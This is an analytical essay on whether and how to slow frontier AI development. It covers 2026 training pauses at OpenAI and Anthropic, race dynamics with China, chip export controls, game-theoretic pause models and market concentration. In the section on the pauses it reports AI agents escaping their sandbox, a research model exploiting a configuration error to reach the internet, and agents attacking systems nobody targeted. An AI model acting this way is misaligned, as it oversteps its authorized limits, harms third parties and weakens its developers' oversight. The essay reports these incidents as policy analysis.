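Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued in 2024 that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking". He meant that its members tend to do things that increase their power, not that they are selfish. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking posts in companies and governments, preferring people who share their worries for jobs and grants, recruiting students, and keeping research secret. Outsiders can't see anyone's motives, and good motives lead to much the same behavior as ambition.

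Ngo thought that society resists people who seem to be gathering power, whatever reasons they give. His examples were journalism that treats AI safety as a conspiracy, attacks on billionaire philanthropy, and a movement for open-source AI that grew partly in reaction. The reaction to Christiano's appointment is another plausible example, because some staff at the agency that housed the institute reportedly objected to his links with effective altruism. Ngo expected these power struggles to get harder as AI became more important, because people who are very good at winning them would join in. He recommended informing the public, building safeguards against anyone gaining too much power, and caring more about decision-makers' competence than about whether they already fear AI.

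Readers objected that Ngo's employer wanted far more power than any safety group. He had acknowledged that AI companies seek power too, but he thought the public already assumed this. Another reader suggested that safety advocates could get better at power struggles. Ngo doubted that greater skill would solve the problem, because people react to the power itself and not only to clumsy ways of gaining it.

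Events in 2026 partly support Ngo, who predicted a reaction close to Karpf's. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that the pace of AI development is a choice, but he opposes letting Amodei set that pace, and would object even if Amodei's concern were sincere. Ngo's argument applies less well, though, to inside work that brings little power. Few people outside a company will resent an engineer who signs a letter or reports a security flaw.

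### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the second half of 2026. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

| When and who | What stopped | Trigger | Length | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Agents' escape and the Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Resumed |
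| August, OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier training run | The same | Until August 28 | Resumed |
| Summer, Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Followed its own security incidents | Several weeks | Apparently resumed |
| September, OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed October 1 |
| Late September, OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Open | Shelved |
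| November, Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei | At least six weeks | Due to begin in January |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) ties OpenAI's partial pause in August to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI used the time to harden its research systems and monitor more of what its models did.

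A month later, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused a wider range of work. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet, which OpenAI fixed before resuming. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company is moving training and testing to offline environments.

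Landau-Taylor had written that nobody could explain how going slower would lead to more care. The eleven-day pause in September is a small counterexample, since engineers used it to find and repair flaws they might otherwise have left for later. The pause is not evidence that extra time would solve harder problems, such as determining a very capable model's goals.

Anthropic's delay is longer and covers an earlier stage of training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models to security and safeguards, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. The effect of these moves could outlast the pause, because fewer people will be working on capabilities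 in January than in November.

Anthropic also paused the general release of some new models, but most of its business went on as usual. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first call for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Anthropic may have made its biggest sacrifice earlier when, according to Amodei, it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

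OpenAI's August and September pauses would have delayed it by 25 days if they had stopped all of its progress and it never made up the time. That is several times the delay from a one-state data center ban in the earlier illustration, although it applies to only one company. It is also small compared with the harm Landau-Taylor alleges. If the founding of OpenAI brought AGI forward by a year, the company would need about fifteen such pairs of pauses to offset that. Anthropic's six weeks would offset about half of a three-month acceleration. Defenders of these companies would answer that they also build their models more carefully than others would have.

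### Why the companies stopped

Security incidents are the clearest cause of OpenAI's pauses. The company paused soon after each of its two incidents and named them as the reason. A company with no safety-minded staff might well have done the same, because agents that break into other firms' systems expose their developer to lawsuits and embarrassment. Cautious insiders may have made the pauses longer or broader, but outsiders can't tell by how much.

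Staff pressure came at a time when it could have influenced executives. The employees' letter appeared between the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first pause, and Altman raised the idea of a broader slowdown with his staff in the week Coxon resigned. But he had already said in July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace development, and the same incidents alarmed both employees and executives. The letter probably made it easier for executives to say in public what some of them already thought.

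The midterm results can't have caused Anthropic's delay, because the company had already disclosed in its share prospectus on October 26 that it was postponing pretraining for more than a month. Anthropic said there that it was delaying to protect the model from theft, but a company has little reason to admit that it paused for fear of regulation. It may still have expected stricter laws, and the government had already forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June. But its leaders were asking for binding rules, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted to avoid regulation, unless they hoped to shape the rules or wanted their rivals bound as well.

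Amodei gave his own reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face agents had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He had rejected a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior.

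He proposed that developers first admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments finally seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. "Pacing" meant slowing progress, not halting it. Altman, who endorsed the essay, said progress would continue but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", in the translation of Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026). Musk also endorsed it. He said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

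In a second essay, in November, Amodei said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the first essay to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the second. He imagines six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, over which the rule would add at most 12 weeks.

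### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In February 2026, nine months before it announced the pretraining delay, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The new policy left it free to continue if it had no significant lead over a competitor. In January, Amodei had published an essay that Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

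Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but later paused anyway. This is good evidence that an insider can change his mind quickly when the facts change, and that written policies are a poor guide to what a company will do. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would pause when doing so would hurt it most. In November it was ahead of its rivals, according to Karpf, and had just raised $81 billion, so it was in a good position to wait. The delay was also consistent with its weaker policy.

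The old pledge also named a condition that employees and journalists could hold the company to, while the present delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz asks how Amodei would find that out, and why anyone should expect him to stop if he did. OpenAI made a similar promise on November 30. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), its leaders would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they want shared standards because the September pause came at "a real competitive cost".

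## Whether slowing one developer hands the lead to a rival

Scott Alexander's race objection, that slowing one developer or country passes the lead to another, applies to all of these routes and is still common. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that a moratorium in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). The think tank pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

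The objection combines four claims:

1. Rivals are close behind.
2. They won't slow down as well.
3. Whoever is ahead will decide who controls AGI.
4. The rival would use it worse.

It needs all four, and a claim can be true of companies without being true of countries.

### How far behind China is

According to Amodei, American AI companies are usually only a few months apart, so one that stopped alone for half a year would probably lose its place. China is a little further behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.AI, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests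 the gap could grow to nine.

Other reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a figure of around 3 percent. But on an index by Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47, which is 28 percent lower.

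A gap measured as a percentage depends heavily on the test. If two models both answer nearly every question correctly, the gap looks tiny even if they differ a lot on harder work. Measuring the gap in months is more useful because we can compare it directly with the length of a slowdown. But these figures all describe public models, and American companies also have unreleased ones, so the real gap may be larger.

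Most of the restrictions so far are far too small to erase a six-month lead. In the earlier illustration, a one-year ban in one state delayed developers by a few days, while a national freeze on new compute delayed them by six months. Such a freeze would erase nearly the whole American lead if Chinese developers continued at their present speed.

### What a follower loses when the leader stops

Chinese developers might not be able to keep up that speed, because some of it comes from following the Americans. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow them. Chinese companies can use methods that American companies have already shown to work, read published research, hire people familiar with the same ideas, or steal secrets. They also use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers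 of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation.

If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of things to copy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out what this does to the time a follower needs to catch up. Let u be the follower's borrowed progress divided by the progress from its own research, at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace and its own research continues at a constant speed, then:

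time to catch up = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the leader pauses, a follower six months behind that borrows nothing catches up in six months. It takes about 8.3 months if half of its progress is borrowed (u = 1) and about 12 if four-fifths is (u = 4). Gan took the 12-month figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the four-fifths share from it, so the formula isn't evidence of how much China borrows. It does show that a six-month lead could allow a pause of more than six months.

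ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American developers' compute, or on their use of AI for research, would shrink the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it. Delaying the public release of finished models would shrink it less, because Chinese developers would also wait longer for new models to learn from. Unfortunately for people who want delay, the measures that best protect the lead also slow research least.

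### Whether rival companies would slow down

Several American executives have endorsed a slower pace, and OpenAI has paused some of its training, so a developer can no longer safely assume that every rival will ignore a pause. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, called in August 2026 for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

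Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what companies would do if they cared about money and survival. The players are three equal developers. Each chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable, while 5 percent goes to safety research and the rest to customers. They start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's payoff is:

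chance that nobody causes a catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (prize × chance of winning it + value of the business)

The developer that finishes first is more likely to win the prize, and a year's head start multiplies its odds against each rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any of the three developers destroys them all. So a developer that speeds up improves its own chance of the prize, while the other two bear much of the added risk. The key safety assumption is that knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower approach is less dangerous.

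| What the developers do | Compute spent on capabilities | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| One slows sharply, and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | 69 for one, about 20 for the others | 57% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

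The objection is strong when applied to companies. A developer that slows alone achieves only about 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring, and on these figures its chance of winning falls from one in three to about 1 percent. Its rivals slow a little because they have less to fear from it, but not nearly enough. This is a good argument for a law that applies to all companies instead of relying on one company to slow down voluntarily.

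These numbers describe only one scenario. Gan took the 75 percent risk of racing from the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that racing developers would spend half their compute on capabilities. If the risk of racing is 25 percent instead, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent. A common rule therefore has an advantage even without extreme pessimism, provided developers learn something useful about safety in the extra time.

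### Chip export controls

A government that restricts its own developers can also restrict foreign ones. American controls on AI chips are the clearest example of one country trying to slow another's most advanced AI development.

In October 2022 the United States began requiring licenses to export the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the government tightened the rules to cover those. But in December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the controls had allowed, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a share of the revenue.

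Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in other countries without importing any. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 tries to stop this by requiring licenses for access to large amounts of such computing power abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the companies, it could cause long delays:

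- Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. It then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.
- Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next flagship model might not come out until the middle of 2027.

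These are forecasts from the first days of the rule, and the companies may have reasons to exaggerate the harm. Z.AI was already late, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, so chips are not the only cause.

The longer record suggests the controls have slowed Chinese AI without stopping it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The United States now has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, 80,000 Hours reports. In the earlier illustration, where effective compute grows ninefold a year, a 16-fold shortage of chips equals about 15 months of growth. That is close to ChinaTalk's estimate of how far behind China would be if it couldn't follow the Americans. The match may be a coincidence, since a country's total compute is not what one developer uses for one model.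 The controls also account for only part of the shortage. China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

Chinese companies have adapted to the controls. Z.AI built GLM-5.4 on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and claims that a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. Moonshot is trying to rent more computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors. DeepSeek is moving its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's. If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, partly because the controls guaranteed it customers, the United States will have gained a delay but helped create a rival it can no longer restrict.

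For now, the controls weaken the objection considerably. A country worried that its rival won't slow down voluntarily can use them to slow it anyway, at least for a while. But doing so makes the rival less likely to trust that country.

### Building abroad

American developers could also avoid a domestic slowdown by building in other countries. The Carnegie Endowment modeled the value of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries, not including China. The United States ranked second, behind the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay to American projects dropped it to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well.

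Construction time explains most of the rankings. A data center takes about 24 months from approval to operation in the United States and 22 in the UAE. If a moratorium adds a year in the United States, a developer that goes to the UAE will have its chips running 14 months sooner. Germany takes 42 months, which is longer than even a delayed American project. The UAE falls to sixth if a long war in the region raises costs and delays construction by a year. Frontier training also now needs far more than 100 megawatts, and few countries have that much spare electricity.

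A national moratorium would probably move many data centers abroad, but China would not necessarily gain them. If OpenAI rents a data center in Finland, it still has the compute. The moratorium then causes less delay, and the United States loses some tax revenue and legal control. The Carnegie Endowment is right to worry more about sites in authoritarian countries, where the host government could seize the chips or demand a say in their use.

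The US government could close much of this gap. It has required licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to the UAE since 2023, and a law limiting American companies' compute could count their data centers abroad. That would make the law much harder to avoid than a ban that covers only American land.

### What being ahead decides

The objection is strongest if AI begins to improve itself quickly. In Gan's scenario, developers racing at full speed need 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to AI that surpasses all human scientists, and only three months for the second half. A country six months behind on the same path would be less than a third of the way there when the leader finished. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that "every month counts" because the United States is only six to nine months ahead. 80,000 Hours quotes him to disagree, but he has a point if progress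 accelerates like this.

A country with a large lead in AI might gain military power that its rivals couldn't match. Rendall and colleagues discuss fears that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers or build an impenetrable missile defense, leaving a rival unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. But the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence in these areas, and some analysts expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it makes much difference.

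A few months' lead can win an AI company customers and investors. But as long as the US government can take a model off the market, as it did with Fable 5, which American company reaches AGI first matters less than which country does.

Building AGI first does not guarantee control over it. As Grace argued, a rival's haste is no reason to rush to build a system that is likely to kill its builders.

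It is easier to judge whether the rival would use AGI worse when comparing countries than when comparing companies. The Carnegie Endowment argues that an authoritarian government would use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad, and would be more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of accidents. That seems plausible to me as a comparison of political systems, although American leaders haven't always welcomed bad news about AI either. The American companies are much harder to rank, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both slow to notice their own models' break-ins.

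The two dangers can be weighed against each other. Suppose a slowdown would lower the chance of losing control of AI from 20 to 15 percent, but raise the chance that China builds AGI first from 10 to 30 percent. The slowdown is then worthwhile only if China building AGI first would be less than a quarter as bad as losing control. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement about racing is about what the real numbers are.

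### When two states would rather pause

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states that care only about themselves would both choose to pause. Each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A state that wins safely gets 1, and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Catastrophe costs both states C. If the winner raced, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, and if it paused, there is none. Racing also makes a state more likely to win. Its expected payoff is:

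P(win) × [s − (1 − s) × C] + P(lose) × [r × (1 − W) − (1 − r) × C]

Here s is the state's own level of safety and r is its rival's. A state's level is 0.85 if it races and 1 if it pauses.

Take two evenly matched states in a contest where the loser gets nothing, so W is 1. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time. If only one races, it wins about 82 percent of the time, using the model's setting for low uncertainty about the technology. When C is 1, a state that races against a pausing rival gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or 0.57. It would get only 0.50 by pausing too, so it races. The table gives one state's payoffs at this cost and two higher ones:

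| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Stable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Both race |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 | Both pause or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Both pause |

When the cost, C, is 1, both states race even though both would do better if they paused. When C is 3, each state prefers to do whatever it expects the other to do. When C is 10, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. Mutual pausing becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6 and becomes the only stable outcome at about 8.9.

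Almost anyone would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so the disagreement is mostly about the 15 percent risk. If a leader thinks the risk is only 2 percent and everything else stays the same, including the racer's 82 percent chance of winning, mutual restraint becomes stable only when C reaches about 18. The result therefore depends on what leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys, summits and new safety institutes as signs that concern is growing, but most of these signs come from before Trump's second term.

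A state that is far behind can be harder to persuade to pause. If the leader would win 95 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause whenever the cost C is positive. The follower still races unless C is about 4 or more, because racing gives it its only real chance of winning.

The model makes restraint look easier than it is. It assumes that a pause removes all of the danger and that one of the states still gets a safe superintelligence afterwards, so it offers little evidence about a permanent ban. It also leaves out cheating. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a moratorium.

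### Cheating during a pause

Gan's model of agreements deals with cheating. The players are a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both promise to stop improving their models and continue only with safety research. Each can then cheat in secret. Each country's payoff is:

- 3.2 if it cheats and the other does not respond in time
- 2.5 if both keep the agreement, before they pay for monitoring
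- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances

Monitoring can deter cheating without catching every cheater. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because both countries then race. With a 32 percent chance of being caught, its expected payoff is 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, which is no better than keeping the agreement. But countries will accept a monitoring burden of at most 1.5, because that is what they gain by avoiding a race.

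The key assumption is that both countries keep installing chips during the pause. The gap between their models stays the same, but a cheater that starts later has more compute and catches up faster. Inspectors have less time to find it, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive:

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Within the limit of 1.5? |
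|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example the agreement can last until about month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly month 32, while doubling it keeps the countries from ever signing. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, which is much longer than either. An agreement could last longer if it also limited new chips, because the growing supply of chips makes cheating faster. That would require inspectors to watch chip factories as well as data centers.

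The agreement is also harder to keep when both countries have equal compute, because the follower could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, too fast for any monitoring the countries would pay for at the baseline cost. The United States therefore faces a tradeoff: chip controls make a pause easier to enforce by keeping China weaker, but they also give China a reason to refuse one.

Gan also considers a leader that slows down without any agreement. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the risk of catastrophe falls from 80 to 29 percent, almost as far as with a mutual pause of the same length, which lowers it to 27. But the leader can't pause much longer than that without losing its lead. Some domestic rules increase the risk. A cap on the leader's monthly risk raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, because the leader slows most near the end, when the follower can catch up with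 a dangerous model and less safety research.

That is the best formal support for the race objection, but it depends on the same illustrative numbers as the rest. The large benefits of a pause also depend on the generous assumption that the danger ends as soon as one country finishes. If the danger lasts until both have finished, a two-year mutual pause leaves the risk at 79 percent instead of 7 percent.

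### Whether slowing at home helps an agreement

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about a pause. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it would let the two countries compare how they test models before release and warn each other about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

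None of this limits training. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposes "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi has called for more international cooperation, but he has also promoted open-source AI, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. The new chip rule took effect the day the two leaders met, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists export controls among their main disagreements.

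People who favor a domestic slowdown reply that it could make an agreement more credible. While American companies are building as fast as they can, China has little reason to believe an American promise to pause. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American race could provoke it to start. They recommend that the United States improve safety on its own and with others.

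In the payoff table, this reply works at a cost of 3, where a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause. A visible American slowdown could raise China's estimate above that level. Domestic laws that let inspectors count chips and check training runs would also give American negotiators something they could offer to show Chinese inspectors. But at a cost of 1, China races whatever it expects the United States to do, and an American pause only makes racing more rewarding. So an American slowdown can reassure China's government enough to pause only if that government already fears losing control of AI.

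Slowing down first also gives up bargaining leverage. If the United States has already stopped, China can enjoy the benefits without promising anything in return. The United States could keep most of that leverage by slowing down for a short, fixed period and extending it only if China allowed inspections and slowed down too. With a lead of about six months, the United States could risk trying this once, and it would learn fairly soon whether China was willing to join.

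## Whether slowing concentrates control in companies or the state

Even someone who wants AGI to arrive later may object to a slowdown that leaves fewer people in charge of it. Concentration of control means that fewer people or bodies decide how to build and use the most capable AI. It can happen in three places:

- In the market, when fewer developers can build frontier models or one of them pulls far ahead.
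- Inside a developer, when fewer people can refuse an instruction or stop a model.
- In the state, when officials gain more say over who builds and uses AI, and fewer of them have to agree.

Concentration in the market and concentration of power within an organization can move in different directions. If a court split one AI company into four, the market would become less concentrated, but each of the four might still have a chief executive whom nobody could overrule. A single public project would make the market as concentrated as possible, yet it could require several independent people to approve each decision.

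Economists often measure the concentration of a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

index = sum of the squares of all market shares, in percent

Four developers with equal market shares score 4 × 25², or 2,500, the threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2010 American merger guidelines. If one drops out and the other three divide its customers equally, the score rises to 3,333. A monopoly scores 10,000. Nobody has a comparable index for the other two kinds of concentration.

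### Concentration without a slowdown

A rule is responsible only for the concentration it adds, and much of the concentration in AI would have happened without it. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million, and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if the trend continued. Building the chip cluster for a run typically costs about ten times as much as the run itself. By his count, only the four or five biggest technology companies, and the developers that had made compute deals with them, could still work at the frontier. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this an oligopoly of five companies. Models that anyone can download spread some of the power, but somebody still has to pay to train them.

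Faster progress could also widen the gap between the leading AI project and its rivals. Once AI outperforms human experts at AI research, the leader could improve its algorithms much faster than its rivals can. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes this scenario and comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. Slowing the leader before then might keep more developers near the frontier. Some people also fear that control will pass to the AI systems themselves, which *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists alongside control by companies and governments. Anyone who thinks this is likely should accept a fair amount of concentrated human control to avoid it.

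### Whether compliance costs favor large firms

A fixed cost is a smaller burden for a company with more revenue. The fifty compliance employees in the earlier example cost $25 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but half for one that earns $50 million. The $25 million is only an illustration, and the American Enterprise Institute's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* calls estimates of AI compliance costs "notoriously unreliable".

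People who make this argument often cite Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU began enforcing it on May 25, 2018, with fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the law's effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertisements, videos and visitor statistics. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that made each visit appear to come from a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They measured a vendor's market share as its share of all links between websites and vendors.

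| Type of vendor | Vendors per site, one week later | Concentration, one week later | Concentration, end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −15% | +17% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | −24% | +25% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | −10% | +2% | −1.5% |
| Visitor statistics | −11% | +6% | −0.2% |
| Social media | −12% | +4% | −3.6% |

Websites dropped small vendors and kept big ones. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one of the two, kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook account for the whole increase in concentration, since concentration among the other vendors fell by 6 percent. The peer-reviewed version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same overall drop in vendors and rise in concentration. A separate study by Peukert and colleagues, using data collected from the United States, also found that concentration rose and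 that Google played a dominant part.

The change one week later is good evidence that the law had an effect, because about three-quarters of the drop in vendors came within two days of the deadline. The cause of later changes is less clear, because websites had been adding vendors for more than a decade and Johnson and colleagues had no clean control group to show what they would have done without the GDPR. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed once they saw nobody was enforcing the law. The overall index rose only from 146 to 171, in a market with hundreds of vendors.

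The study is also weaker evidence about compliance costs than people often assume, because it measured which suppliers websites chose, not what the suppliers spent on lawyers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large vendors because they offered better products or seemed legally safer. An AI law could similarly push cautious customers toward large developers. A bank that is accountable for its software may prefer a well-known developer with a safety certificate, even if the law exempts smaller developers.

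Size thresholds spare smaller developers most of the direct cost. SB 53's main duties don't apply to developers with revenue of $500 million or less, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains. In the example above, a developer just over that line would spend 5 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one below it would avoid nearly all of the cost. The privacy association IAPP adds that California can fine only the large developers. Belfield thinks a compute threshold works well because a company that can afford a frontier training run can afford the paperwork.

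Thresholds work less well when laws differ, although a large developer can assign a team to each law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that American bills usually set a high threshold for training compute and often add one for revenue or the cost of compute. The EU's compute threshold is lower and has no minimum revenue, so it can cover a start-up with rich investors and few customers. METR (2026) points out that New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, much sooner than California does, and that Illinois now has a third state law.

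The market for AI audits may itself become concentrated. By the end of 2018, websites used more than twice as many privacy compliance tools as before the GDPR, and the market for those tools had become 56 percent more concentrated. If Congress required AI developers to hire licensed auditors, a handful of auditing firms might decide what counts as safe. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest shared supervisory services to reduce the burden on small developers, but accept that the largest developers could still afford oversight more easily.

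None of this has much effect on the number of frontier developers today. Even $25 million a year is trivial next to the cost of the chips. Compliance costs would matter more in a market for smaller models, where many companies could otherwise compete. A legislature that wants to slow only AGI therefore has good reason to keep its thresholds high.

### Who gains when compute is scarce

A restriction on compute is a bigger threat to competition. Suppose an established developer has 300 units of compute and plans to triple that within a year. A newcomer has 10 and plans to reach 100. Here is how much of their combined compute the newcomer would have under different rules:

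| Rule | Established developer | Newcomer | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| No restriction | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| All growth stops | 300 | 10 | 3% |
| Construction ban, but the established developer may finish half its planned additions | 600 | 10 | 2% |
| Cap of 300 on each developer | 300 | 100 | 25% |

A complete freeze preserves the established developer's lead. The usual kind of moratorium may increase that lead, because established companies are more likely to have buildings under construction or permits in hand. A cap on each developer shrinks it, because the cap restricts the biggest developer first. The table's numbers are invented, but the last three rows would be in the same order for any newcomer that grows faster than the leader and has nothing under construction.

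Local opposition may also favor rich companies. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders observe that opponents mostly defeat early, speculative proposals, while well-funded developers can fight back. The developers of the OpenAI campus in Saline, Michigan, sued the township of 3,000 people after its officials voted no, and got a settlement that let them build. A small company that needed the same land would probably have gone elsewhere or given up.

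The November sell-off also hurt the smaller firms that rent out computing power much more than it hurt Amazon and Alphabet. If the smaller firms fail, the developers that rent from them will have fewer suppliers to choose from.

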